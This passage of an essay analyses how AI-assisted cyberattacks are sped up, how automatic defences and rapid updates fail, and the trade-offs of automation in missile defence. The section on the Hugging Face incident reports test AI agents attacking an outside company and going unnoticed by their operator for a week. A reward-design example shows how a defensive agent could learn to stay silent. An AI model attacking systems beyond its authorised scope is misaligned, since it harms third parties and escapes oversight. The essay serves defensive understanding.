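On 1 December Microsoft described a second fast intrusion, at an internet provider. The intruders queried customer records seven minutes after their first detected activity, and within 13 minutes they had planted software on three more servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* (2026) adds that an AI tool helped with parts of the operation, but that the evidence doesn't establish that the operation ran entirely without people. Microsoft inferred the tool's role partly from how quickly the intruders diagnosed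 an unexpected obstacle and got round it. The intruders may have been inside before their activity showed up in the logs, so the seven-minute figure could understate how long they took.

Other intrusions with such tools have taken longer. In a November alert about ARTEX, the FBI reported that some attackers had gained privileged access, such as an administrator has, less than three hours after choosing a target. A well-prepared team could respond in that time, but DIVD reportedly needed more than a day to contain intruders who also used an AI agent.

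### Averages and records

Defenders need to know what is typical as well as what attackers can do. The most widely quoted average is the 29-minute breakout time in CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026), which also gives the 27-second record. Both figures come from criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike, which sells security software, observed in 2025. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the average was 65 per cent faster than the year before. If that means speed rose by 65 per cent, the average in 2024 was about 48 minutes.

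The average is about 64 times as long as the record, so they call for different defences. Against an intruder who needs 27 seconds, only an automatic response is likely to be in time. Against one who needs 29 minutes, an alert team has a chance, but matching the average isn't enough. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder who hasn't yet reached a second machine is equally likely to do so in any given minute. With an average of 29 minutes, the share of intruders who have broken out after t minutes is

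1 − e^(−t/29)

A team that responds in 29 minutes is then too late for 63 per cent of intrusions. A team that responds in ten minutes is too late for 29 per cent, and one that takes the full 71 minutes of the 1-10-60 rule is too late for 91 per cent. Real breakout times won't follow this curve exactly, but a few very slow intruders can also raise the real average and make the typical intruder seem slower than they are.

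CrowdStrike presents its figures as evidence that AI is speeding up attackers. AI is probably part of the explanation, but the average covers criminal intrusions in general, whether or not the intruders used AI. People can also be very fast without it. In its *Threat Hunting Report*, published in August, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The company's summary lists this among attacks on trusted logins and doesn't mention an AI agent, so the speed alone doesn't prove that a machine was in charge.

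The number of fast attackers is harder to establish than their speed. Nicole's *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (2026) reports that Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, said the company had tracked 26 "agentic adversaries" in 30 days. The security company Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running AI attack tools on 8,105 machines. But as Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* argues about a similar count, such totals don't show how many of the tools were used maliciously, since companies also use them for authorised tests.

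Defenders also have less time before an intrusion begins. When researchers publish code that demonstrates a flaw, attackers can adapt it. In the first half of 2026, CrowdStrike observed attackers exploiting flaws for which such code was public, and 88 per cent of that exploitation came within 48 hours of the code's release. The figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, but a company that installs patches once a month will often be weeks late in fixing those.

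### The British warning

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, has less reason to exaggerate than the companies that sell security software. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Part of the rise may come from victims recognising such attacks more often after the publicity about them, but the agency says organisations in several sectors have reported incidents.

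*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the NCSC's comparison of AI attack tools with human attackers. The tools work faster, search more exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. But they give a typical attacker no new abilities, and the agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". It also found that the tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier.

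The low cost may matter as much as the speed. A company with a forgotten password on one of its systems used to have a fair chance that nobody would bother to look for it. If an attacker can cheaply send an agent to search thousands of companies, that chance largely disappears.

David Chismon, one of the post's three authors, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. He thinks AI systems that defend a network by themselves are not yet mature enough to rely on.

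### Seven days to find the source

Even when people know that an attack has happened, they may not know who can stop it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own and took steps to contain them. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, describes the events.

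The agents were being tested on their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The incident was a compromise for Hugging Face, because outsiders had got into its systems, but closer to a failure for OpenAI, because no intruder was directing the agents.

OpenAI discovered the attack seven days after it ended. In the meantime, Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents, and it didn't yet know that it needed to. OpenAI was still in the detection stage of the human decision loop four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

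### Decoys

One weakness of AI attackers is that they fall for decoys more readily than human attackers do. Decoys include false login details and files that no legitimate user has a reason to open. Using or opening a decoy sets off an alarm.

The Straits Times reports that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5 per cent of the time in a comparison published in June 2026 by Horizon3, a company that sells automated security tests. Some of the newest models did so more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for human hackers. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, says this is because the models were trained on public security material, so they tend to open whatever resembles it, and because they have little information about how a real company arranges its network.

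Several decoys should work better than one. If an attacker falls for each decoy with probability p, the chance that he falls for at least one of n is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At Horizon3's rates, two decoys would catch about 95 per cent of AI attackers and 60 per cent of human ones. This assumes each decoy has an independent chance of catching an attacker, which is optimistic, since an attacker who recognises one may recognise the next.

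According to figures from Antani's company, an AI agent sent against 100 companies with one decoy each will avoid the alarm at about 21 of them. These figures don't support his claim that well-placed decoys, together with a process for containing the attack, can make AI attackers "completely obsolete". He does advise companies to keep other protections, because a capable attacker may recognise a decoy.

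A decoy can shorten the time to detect an intrusion, but not the time to respond. If the agent opens the decoy after one minute and takes the data after five, the defender has four minutes to decide and act. If it opens the decoy after taking the data, the warning comes too late. The NCSC recommends decoys partly because they can waste an agent's time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. This delay lengthens the protection time in Schwartau's condition.

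### Later stages and second attempts

AI models are also better at breaking into systems than at the later stages of an attack. Ensign InfoSecurity, a security company in Singapore, tested ten models and published the results in August 2026. All ten got into the test system, which Ensign called a "trivial task", but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. This is encouraging for defenders, because the most serious harm usually comes after the first entry. It doesn't prove that systems are safe, though, since up to half the models managed the later stages and newer models may do better.

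An attack with many stages can fail at any of them. Suppose an intrusion has five stages and an agent completes each with probability 0.8. The agent gets through all five about 33 per cent of the time. If it can retry each failed stage once with the same chance of success, its probability of completing each stage rises to 0.96, and it gets through all five about 82 per cent of the time. Quick recovery from errors, like that in Microsoft's first case, can therefore make up for a good deal of unreliability.

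Each extra attempt also gives the defender another sign of the intrusion. Microsoft found that the intruders at the internet provider left a lot of evidence because they adapted rapidly and often repeated their own work. A system that locks an account after a few failed attempts removes much of the advantage of retrying, but an analyst who reads about the failures the next morning is too late to do the same.

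### Weaknesses that people can close beforehand

The NCSC found that AI attackers mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, so much of the defence can take place before an attack, when people have time. The agency says that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Its annual report supports this. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting public-facing software, sending deceptive messages, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote access services.

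Installing a patch in advance protected machines from Slammer, however fast it spread. Microsoft had released the patch six months before the worm appeared. Machines without it depended on a response that came as much as an hour later.

The victim in Microsoft's five-minute case could also have acted beforehand. GitHub, the website where many programmers keep their code, scans public code for exposed credentials and alerts the owner. The owner then has to cancel the credential, because deleting it from the code still leaves it in older versions, and someone may already have copied it. Microsoft also advises companies to give each application only the access it needs, which limits what an intruder can take with a credential that nobody has cancelled.

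None of this closes a flaw that nobody knows about. On 20 November Amazon reported a campaign against universities in East Asia. Some long attempts failed, but one led to the discovery and exploitation of a previously unknown flaw. The intruders at DIVD used two such flaws. In December, the NCSC followed its statement with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that the progress of AI models changes the risk for every organisation. If agents start to find new flaws regularly, defenders will have to rely more on containing intruders quickly, the step at which people are slowest.

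## Automatic defences and rapid updates that spread faults

Because an intruder can start taking data within five minutes, security software can be set to act before an analyst has read the alert. In automatic containment, the software cuts off a suspicious machine or account first, and a person checks afterwards. This can stop attacks that people would be too slow to stop, but it can also lock out a company's own staff. The software also needs constant updates, and because these can be delivered quickly, a faulty one can spread just as fast.

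### How automatic containment works

A program on each machine records events such as logins, new files and connections to other machines. A detector scores each event, say from 0 to 100, by how closely it resembles an attack. When a score passes a threshold, a rule disables the account or disconnects the machine from everything except the security team's tools. An analyst then examines the evidence and either investigates further or restores access.

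Some detectors look for known signs of attack, such as a file identical to a known virus, and so miss anything new. Others learn what is normal on a network and flag departures from it. These can catch new attacks, but they raise more false alarms, since people often do unusual things for good reasons. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) point out in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* that analysts then have to examine the alerts in more detail, which takes time.

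A report from a NATO workshop discusses defensive programs that would react far faster than people. Their possible responses range from restricting a machine's connections to shutting it down. In one proposed design, the program first compares an event with known patterns. If there is no clear match, it uses a model that keeps learning. If that doesn't settle the matter, it refers the decision to a person, provided that someone is reachable and there is enough time. Otherwise it estimates the outcomes of its options or falls back on an action that its designers chose beforehand, so nobody would check decisions that were both difficult and urgent.

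### False alarms against minutes saved

Suppose a company's detector scores 100,000 events a month and raises an alarm for the 200 that score above 90. Two of these are real intrusions and 198 are harmless. Only about one harmless event in 500 triggers an alarm, but 99 per cent of the alarms are false because intrusions are so rare.

An analyst takes 30 minutes to check each alarm. If the software isolates every machine immediately instead of waiting for the analyst, the two intruders lose 30 minutes each, but so do 198 employees. The company loses 99 hours of work to take one hour from the intruders.

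Isolating machines immediately may still be worthwhile despite the false alarms. If an hour of work costs $50, the false alarms cost $4,950 a month. If intruders take 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine, with a constant chance of doing so each minute, about 64 per cent would reach one before the analyst finished. Immediate isolation prevents about 1.3 such moves a month, at roughly $3,800 each. Cleaning up after an intruder who has spread through a network usually costs far more.

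The company could raise the threshold to 98, leaving one real alarm and nine false ones. The false alarms would then cost only $225 a month, but one of the intruders would have his half-hour. Catching him too costs the remaining $4,725 a month, or about $7,300 for each move prevented. This is the figure to look at when choosing a threshold, rather than the $3,800 average, which also includes the intruder caught for $225.

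The calculation also assumes that every machine costs the same to isolate. If one of the false alarms disconnected a server that takes $100,000 of orders an hour, the half-hour outage would cost $50,000, ten times as much as all the other false alarms together. The company might reasonably isolate laptops automatically and have a person decide whether to isolate the server, but an attacker who guessed this would target the server.

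False alarms also wear out the people who answer them, so designers try to discourage them. Kott and colleagues' workshop sketched a simple defensive agent that learns from rewards. One part of its reward is

c × (justified calls for help / false calls for help)

where c sets how much this part counts. By this measure, an agent with one justified call and one false call scores 1 × c. An agent with nine justified calls and ten false ones scores only 0.9 × c, though it has caught nine times as many attacks. The rest of the formula might compensate, but a reward like this could easily teach an agent to stay quiet when it is unsure.

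### Provoking a defence

An attacker who knows a containment rule can trigger it deliberately. For example, many companies lock an account after a few wrong passwords. If three failures lock an account for 30 minutes, someone who knows the usernames of 1,000 employees can keep them all out with 6,000 wrong guesses an hour, or fewer than two a second. The attacker doesn't need to know any passwords or get into the network.

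Attackers can also forge the return address on some kinds of internet traffic. Suppose a business's firewall automatically blocks any address that appears to attack it. An attacker can forge the address of the company that processes the business's card payments, and the firewall will block the payments. Defenders can list addresses that the firewall must never block, but an attacker who can forge one of them can then avoid the automatic block.

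Defences that all follow the same rule are easier to trigger on a large scale. Kott and colleagues imagine a network in which every gateway, a machine that passes traffic from one part to another, slows down when one source suddenly sends much more than usual. This is sensible for a single gateway, but in an emergency all the gateways might slow down together, just when people most needed the network. The workshop's participants thought that human operators avoid some of these failures because they don't all reason in the same way.

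Detectors that learn from experience have a further weakness, because an attacker can influence what they learn by manipulating their inputs. He might repeat a harmless version of his planned activity for weeks, until the detector's model treats it as normal. He could also make ordinary work resemble an attack.

### Updates that skip the queue

Attackers keep changing their methods, so detectors and rules soon go out of date. The makers of these defences release ordinary software to a few machines first and widen the release only if those machines keep working. This is too slow when an attack is in progress, so they have built a second, faster route for updates to detectors and rules.

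In 2019, Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks, had a slow route and a fast route for releasing changes. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, by the company's chief technology officer at the time, describes both (Graham-Cumming, 2019). New software went out over hours or days, first to a site that only employees used, then to some non-paying customers, then to three test sites, and finally to the rest of the world. Firewall rules went through a system called Quicksilver, which could usually change every machine worldwide in less than 2.3 seconds.

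Graham-Cumming defends the fast route with an example from that May. Attackers had begun exploiting a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, soon after its announcement. Cloudflare sent out a rule that blocked the attacks, protecting customers who had not had time to install the patch.

CrowdStrike also had two routes for updating Falcon, its security software. New versions of the program went to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Descriptions of suspicious behaviour, which the company calls Rapid Response Content, went out separately and much faster, and customers could not hold them back. Content that the program can't handle will crash it just as a mistake in its code would, even though CrowdStrike stresses that the content is configuration data and not code.

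Rapid updates can also spread one false alarm to thousands of machines. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software wrongly identified an essential Windows file as a virus. On machines running Windows XP, the software removed or isolated the file, as it would a real virus. The machines then lost their network connections and kept restarting.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first input

At 04:09 Greenwich time on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update to collect information about possible new attack techniques. Windows machines that received it began to crash. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

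CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when programmers added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. They defined 21 inputs for it, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st input was set to a "wildcard", which accepts any value, because Falcon then did not need to read that input. The tests and the four updates released in March and April all used a wildcard there.

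The July update required a particular value in the 21st input. A program that checks new content approved it, because the definition also had 21 inputs. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and so read memory beyond the end of the list. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole machine.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, an average of about 1,800 per second while it was available. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

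Machines that were switched off or offline during the 78 minutes were unaffected. Withdrawing the update came too late for those that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so a machine would often crash again before it could download the corrected file. GeekWire explained that the fix was to start the machine in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that staff had to do this by hand on each machine unless their administrators could automate it. If each repair took a technician 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. Machines with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key, which was hard to retrieve if the company kept its keys on a server that had crashed.

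On Saturday 20 July Microsoft released a repair tool that ran from a USB stick, SecurityWeek reported, but someone still had to take the stick to each machine. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. On 24 July the number of Windows machines with Falcon online was 97 per cent of what it had been before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99 per cent. These percentages make the recovery look faster than it was, because they include machines that never crashed. If half the machines had crashed, for example, the 24 July figure would mean that about 6 per cent of those were still down.

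CrowdStrike has since made Falcon check the length of the list, and now tests every input without using a wildcard. It also releases this content in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install it.

### The firewall rule of July 2019

Cloudflare's outage on 2 July 2019 began at 13:42, when an engineer released a firewall rule worldwide. The rule was in test mode, so it would examine traffic without blocking any, but it contained a badly written search pattern that still had to run on that traffic.

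Part of the pattern looked for anything, followed by anything, followed by an equals sign. "Anything" can be any length, so the program could divide the text in many ways, and it tried them one after another. Graham-Cumming counts the steps for a simplified version. Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, "x=xx" takes 33 and "x=xxx" takes 45. With 20 x's after the equals sign, it takes 555. These counts fit the formula

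steps = n² + 7n + 15

where n is the number of x's after the equals sign. With 1,000 of them, the program would need about a million steps to find a match that a person can see at a glance. Processors across Cloudflare's network were soon fully occupied, and the company lost about 80 per cent of its traffic.

The outage lasted 27 minutes. The first alarm came after three minutes, and staff needed another 17 to rule out an attack, identify the firewall as the cause and propose switching it off everywhere. Switching it off took the last seven minutes. Staff couldn't log in to the control panel at first, because its login system depended on the network that had failed. Some had also lost their access because they hadn't used the panel recently.

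The rule was not urgent, but Cloudflare's procedure allowed any firewall rule to go out worldwide immediately. Afterwards the company planned to release rules in stages, except during active attacks. It also restored a limit on processor use that its programmers had removed by mistake a few weeks earlier. Graham-Cumming believed these changes would prevent such an outage from ever happening again.

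### The bot-detection file of November 2025

Cloudflare's next outage on this scale came on 18 November 2025. The company uses a trained model to score how likely a website visitor is to be a bot, or automated program. A file lists the features, or traits, that the model considers. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a database produced a new version every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

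That morning, a change to the database's permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. Cloudflare's software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200, and the software crashed when it tried to load it. (Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, though going from 60 features to more than 200 would take more than that.)

Engineers were changing the permissions on one part of the database at a time. The file could be good or bad depending on which part produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also happened to go down, and some staff thought an attacker was behind both. Making changes gradually usually limits a fault, but here it made the fault harder to recognise.

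An automatic test detected the trouble at 11:31, three minutes after customers first saw errors, but Cloudflare's staff didn't stop the faulty files until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06. The main outage lasted about three hours, though Cloudflare later gave its length as about two hours and ten minutes.

On an older version of Cloudflare's software, the same file did not cause a crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that automatically blocked bots also blocked real people. Changing the threshold would not have helped, because everyone had the same score.

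An outage in a defence can also expose its users to attack. Some companies could get back online by routing their traffic around Cloudflare, but doing so removed its filtering. Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for companies to ask after the outage, including who had approved such emergency changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

### The test tool of December 2025

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was protecting customers from a flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. The flaw had the maximum severity rating of 10, and Cloudflare had already released firewall rules to block attacks on it, according to TechInformed. Engineers were also gradually increasing how much of each request the firewall could examine, from 128 kilobytes to a megabyte.

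An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off through a system that changed every machine within seconds. They followed the standard procedure for disabling a rule, but nobody had used it on a rule of this type. Using it this time triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the affected customers accounted for 28 per cent of its web traffic and that the outage lasted about 25 minutes.

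After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to prevent a single update from causing so much damage. It believed the planned safeguards would have helped in December, but it had not finished installing them.

### Repairing the update system

The company then gave this work priority over everything else. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), which includes the plan and the announcement of its completion, says that most internal configuration changes now go out gradually and are reversed automatically if something goes wrong. Software that receives an unreadable file keeps using the old one. If it has no old file, it either lets traffic through with reduced checks or blocks it, whichever is safer for that product. Cloudflare also created emergency access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026.

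The repairs themselves caused an outage on 20 February 2026, when Cloudflare was automating the removal of customers' internet addresses from its network, a task employees had done by hand. The new program was supposed to request a list of addresses awaiting removal, but it left a value blank, so the database returned every customer's addresses. The program then began deleting them all (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

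It worked through the list step by step and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks of addresses, or 22 a minute, when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. At that rate it would have taken more than three hours to finish, whereas the December change reached the whole network within a minute. People responded more slowly in February, but three-quarters of the addresses survived because the fault spread slowly enough for someone to interrupt it. Restoring the rest took until 23:03, just over five hours after the first withdrawals. Tuber and Trumic give a total of six hours and seven minutes, which seems an hour too long.

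### NotPetya

These outages were accidental, but an intruder who takes over an update channel can quickly send harmful code to every machine that accepts updates from it. The most destructive example is NotPetya, which began on 27 June 2017. Intruders had taken control of the update servers for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes, and used them to put malicious software on customers' machines.

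NotPetya looked like ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, but paying could not bring the files back. Once on a company's network, it spread by itself. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March, and it collected passwords from each machine's memory and used them to log in to others. The stolen passwords gave it access even to patched machines.

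According to Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), in *Wired*, the network of a large Ukrainian bank went down in 45 seconds. The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Odessa office, and the attack disabled its systems around the world. Maersk lost every copy of the data that controlled who could log in to what, except one in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

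Releasing updates in stages would not necessarily have prevented this. The security company ESET found that the intruders had been hiding a back door in M.E.Doc's updates since April. The back door did no visible damage at first, so a customer who tested an update on a few machines for a week would probably have approved it. The suppliers also could not safely send out a clean version through the same servers, which Ukrainian police seized on 4 July, a week after the attack.

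### Welchia

An unauthorised update can be harmful even if its author means to help. In August 2003 the Blaster worm began infecting Windows machines through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. A week later another worm, Welchia, began entering machines through the same flaw. It removed Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine.

Each copy of Welchia searched for these machines by sending out large numbers of pings, short messages that check whether a machine is present at an address. The traffic congested many networks, including those of Air Canada and the US Navy and Marine Corps. Network staff had to fight Welchia much as they fought Blaster.

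Welchia gave owners no chance to test the patch or choose when to restart. Nobody could recall the program, so it kept spreading until staff removed it or it reached the date in 2004 when it was programmed to delete itself. CrowdStrike, by contrast, withdrew its update after 78 minutes.

### How much a delay costs

Security companies reply that slower updates would leave their customers exposed. Attackers use published code quickly, which supports this claim. In CrowdStrike's figures, 88 per cent of the exploitation came within 48 hours of the code's publication. Amazon reported attempts to exploit the React flaw within hours of its disclosure in December 2025.

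However, a delay of a few hours does much less harm than one of a few days. If the exploitation in CrowdStrike's figures was spread evenly over the 48 hours, each hour accounted for about 1.8 per cent of the total. A release that widened steadily over four hours would delay the update by two hours for the average customer, exposing them to less than 4 per cent of the total. The true share could be larger if attackers rush to use new code, or smaller if they need time to adapt it.

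Older evidence favoured much longer delays. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), Beattie, Arnold and colleagues weighed the risk of installing a faulty patch against the risk of an attack on an unpatched machine, and found that the best times to install were about 10 and 30 days after release. Attackers now move too quickly for either to be good general advice, but it is still right to weigh these two risks against each other.

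A fast release makes sense when

aD > qF

where a is the harm that attackers would do in each hour of delay, D is the delay in hours, q is the chance that the update is faulty, and F is the extra harm if a faulty update reaches everyone at once.

Suppose a company protects a million machines, and a faulty update would cost $500 a machine, or $500 million in total. If one update in 10,000 is faulty, the expected cost of sending an update immediately is $50,000. If the alternative is an average delay of two hours, sending it immediately is worthwhile when attackers would otherwise do more than $25,000 of damage an hour. If each victim loses $10,000, attackers would have to break into at least three of the million machines an hour. They could easily break into more during a serious attack, but a routine rule against an attack that nobody is using would not justify the risk of an immediate update.

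The chance of a fault is hard to estimate. Cloudflare handled 476 changes to its firewall rules in the 60 days before the 2019 outage, and it had not had a global outage for six years. If it had made changes at that rate throughout, about one in 17,000 would have brought down the network. But a few outages are too little evidence for a reliable estimate. Multiplying losses by probabilities also understates the harm when hospitals and airlines fail on the same morning.

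The companies' outages suggest that they used their fast routes too freely. CrowdStrike's update was meant to collect information, the 2019 firewall rule was only a test, and in December 2025 the rules against the React flaw were already in place when engineers switched off the test tool. Cloudflare considered frequent updates to its bot-detection file important, but the model could have worked with a slightly older file. In its plan after the December outage, the company accepted that being able to change its whole network almost instantly is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

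## Missile defence and the risk of automatic escalation

Cloudflare could usually have waited a few hours before changing its whole network. The crew of a warship under missile attack may have only seconds, so navies let some weapons fire without human approval. Such a weapon can kill people by mistake, and a mistaken strike on another country's forces could start a war.

White (2026), a deputy director at the US Army War College, names three defences that can fire automatically. Aegis controls the missiles on many American warships, Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a single ship at close range, and Iron Dome shoots down rockets aimed at Israeli towns. In each, software predicts where the incoming weapon will be and aims at that point. Crews can also run such systems in slower modes, where a person approves the shot.

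### Seconds for a ship's gun

The time a close-in gun has to destroy an incoming missile is

t = (R − Rmin)/v

R is the distance at which the gun can start hitting the missile, and v is the missile's speed. Rmin is the closest distance at which the gun can destroy the missile without the wreckage striking the ship.

Suppose that R is 2,000 metres and Rmin is 500 metres. The gun then has 5 seconds to engage a missile flying at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, and 1.9 seconds to engage one flying at 800 metres a second. A sailor who needed two seconds to check a screen and press a button would use up all the time available against the faster missile.

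The ship's radar can see the missile sooner, but a missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon for most of its flight. For a radar h1 metres above the sea and a missile at h2 metres, the farthest visible distance in kilometres is about

d = 4.1 × (√h1 + √h2)

A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.5 kilometres away. A missile travelling at about 300 metres per second would then reach the ship in 92 seconds, and one travelling at about 800 metres per second would reach it in 34. A crew could approve one shot in 34 seconds, but if four of the faster missiles appear together and each approval takes ten seconds, the fourth will hit the ship before the crew can approve a shot at it.

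People therefore make their most useful decision beforehand, when they choose whether to switch the gun to automatic, and either choice can go wrong. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, whose Phalanx was on standby, killing 37 sailors. In February 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in an automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri, a few kilometres away, released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming missile. The Jarrett's gun fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

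### The price of thirty seconds

An intercontinental missile is easiest to find during its boost phase, while its engines are burning and before it has released its warhead and any decoys. In a 2003 study of boost-phase defence, the American Physical Society put this phase at about four minutes for liquid-fuelled missiles and three or less for solid-fuelled ones. The defence would need 45 to 65 seconds to detect the missile and work out where to aim. If a solid-fuelled missile burns for 170 seconds, that leaves the interceptor at most 125 seconds to reach it.

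Any time spent deciding whether to launch an interceptor leaves it less time to reach its target. An interceptor that averages 5 kilometres a second loses 150 kilometres of reach if someone takes 30 seconds to approve the launch. Even after those 30 seconds, it may be too early to tell whether the rocket carries a warhead or a satellite.

The society returned to the subject in 2025 and considered interceptors in orbit. It estimated that a defence against ten solid-fuelled North Korean missiles launched in quick succession would need about 16,000 interceptors if it fired without delay, and about 36,000 if it allowed 30 seconds for a decision.

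Most of the increase comes from geometry. Interceptors in low orbit move round the Earth, so there must be enough of them for some to be within reach at any moment. The area each can cover grows with the square of its flight time. If a 30-second pause cuts that time from 90 seconds to 60, each interceptor covers four-ninths of its former area and the defence needs 2.25 times as many, which is the ratio between the two estimates. A government that wanted a person to approve each launch would have to pay for 20,000 more interceptors, so it would be under great pressure to leave the person out.

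### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's inquiry, Patriot's software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.

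The crew had about one minute to decide. The Tornado didn't answer the coded radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft. The inquiry thought that the aircraft's equipment had probably failed without warning its pilots. The battery couldn't try a second, simpler code because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little information about what other units could see. They believed that a missile was coming for them, and fired. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the Tornado's course would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it.

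On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 over Iraq. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile, and US Central Command's investigation found that the operators had believed the report. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer told a battery to bring its launchers from standby to ready. The battery was set to fire automatically, so it fired once the launchers were ready. People were involved at every step, but nobody ordered the battery to shoot at that aircraft.

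In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that crews had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software misclassified an aircraft as a missile on only one mission in 10,000, it would give about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that believed every warning would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

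More time would have helped the Tornado's crew, but time alone is not enough to prevent such mistakes. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing 290 people. The captain approved the missile launch himself. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, yet some of the crew reported it descending towards them.

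### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

Nuclear warning systems allow more time, because a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The best-known false alarms show how people used that time.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning centre in Colorado and at other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, none of which reported a missile. Within about six minutes, the officers had established that the alarm was false.

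The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar. The warning centre constantly sent test messages reporting zero incoming missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Screens showed two missiles, then 220, and bomber crews started their engines. The numbers differed between command posts, which made officers suspicious, and the sensors again showed no missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

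The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more, after mistaking sunlight on high clouds for the flames of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, could not launch missiles himself, but he had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the warning was real. Ground radars could have confirmed an attack only later, when the missiles rose above the horizon. Petrov reported a false alarm, partly because he didn't expect the Americans to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. Much of this account depends on his recollections.

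In both American cases, the most useful thing people did was consult a second source that didn't share the fault. Petrov had no such source and relied on his knowledge of how a war would probably begin, which the satellite software didn't have. These checks take minutes, and a missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in ten. A six-minute check, like the one in 1979, would leave four minutes for everything else.

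Three alarms that ended well are weak evidence that people will always respond correctly. If people responded correctly to only four such alarms in five, they would still get three in a row right about half the time.

### The flash-war argument

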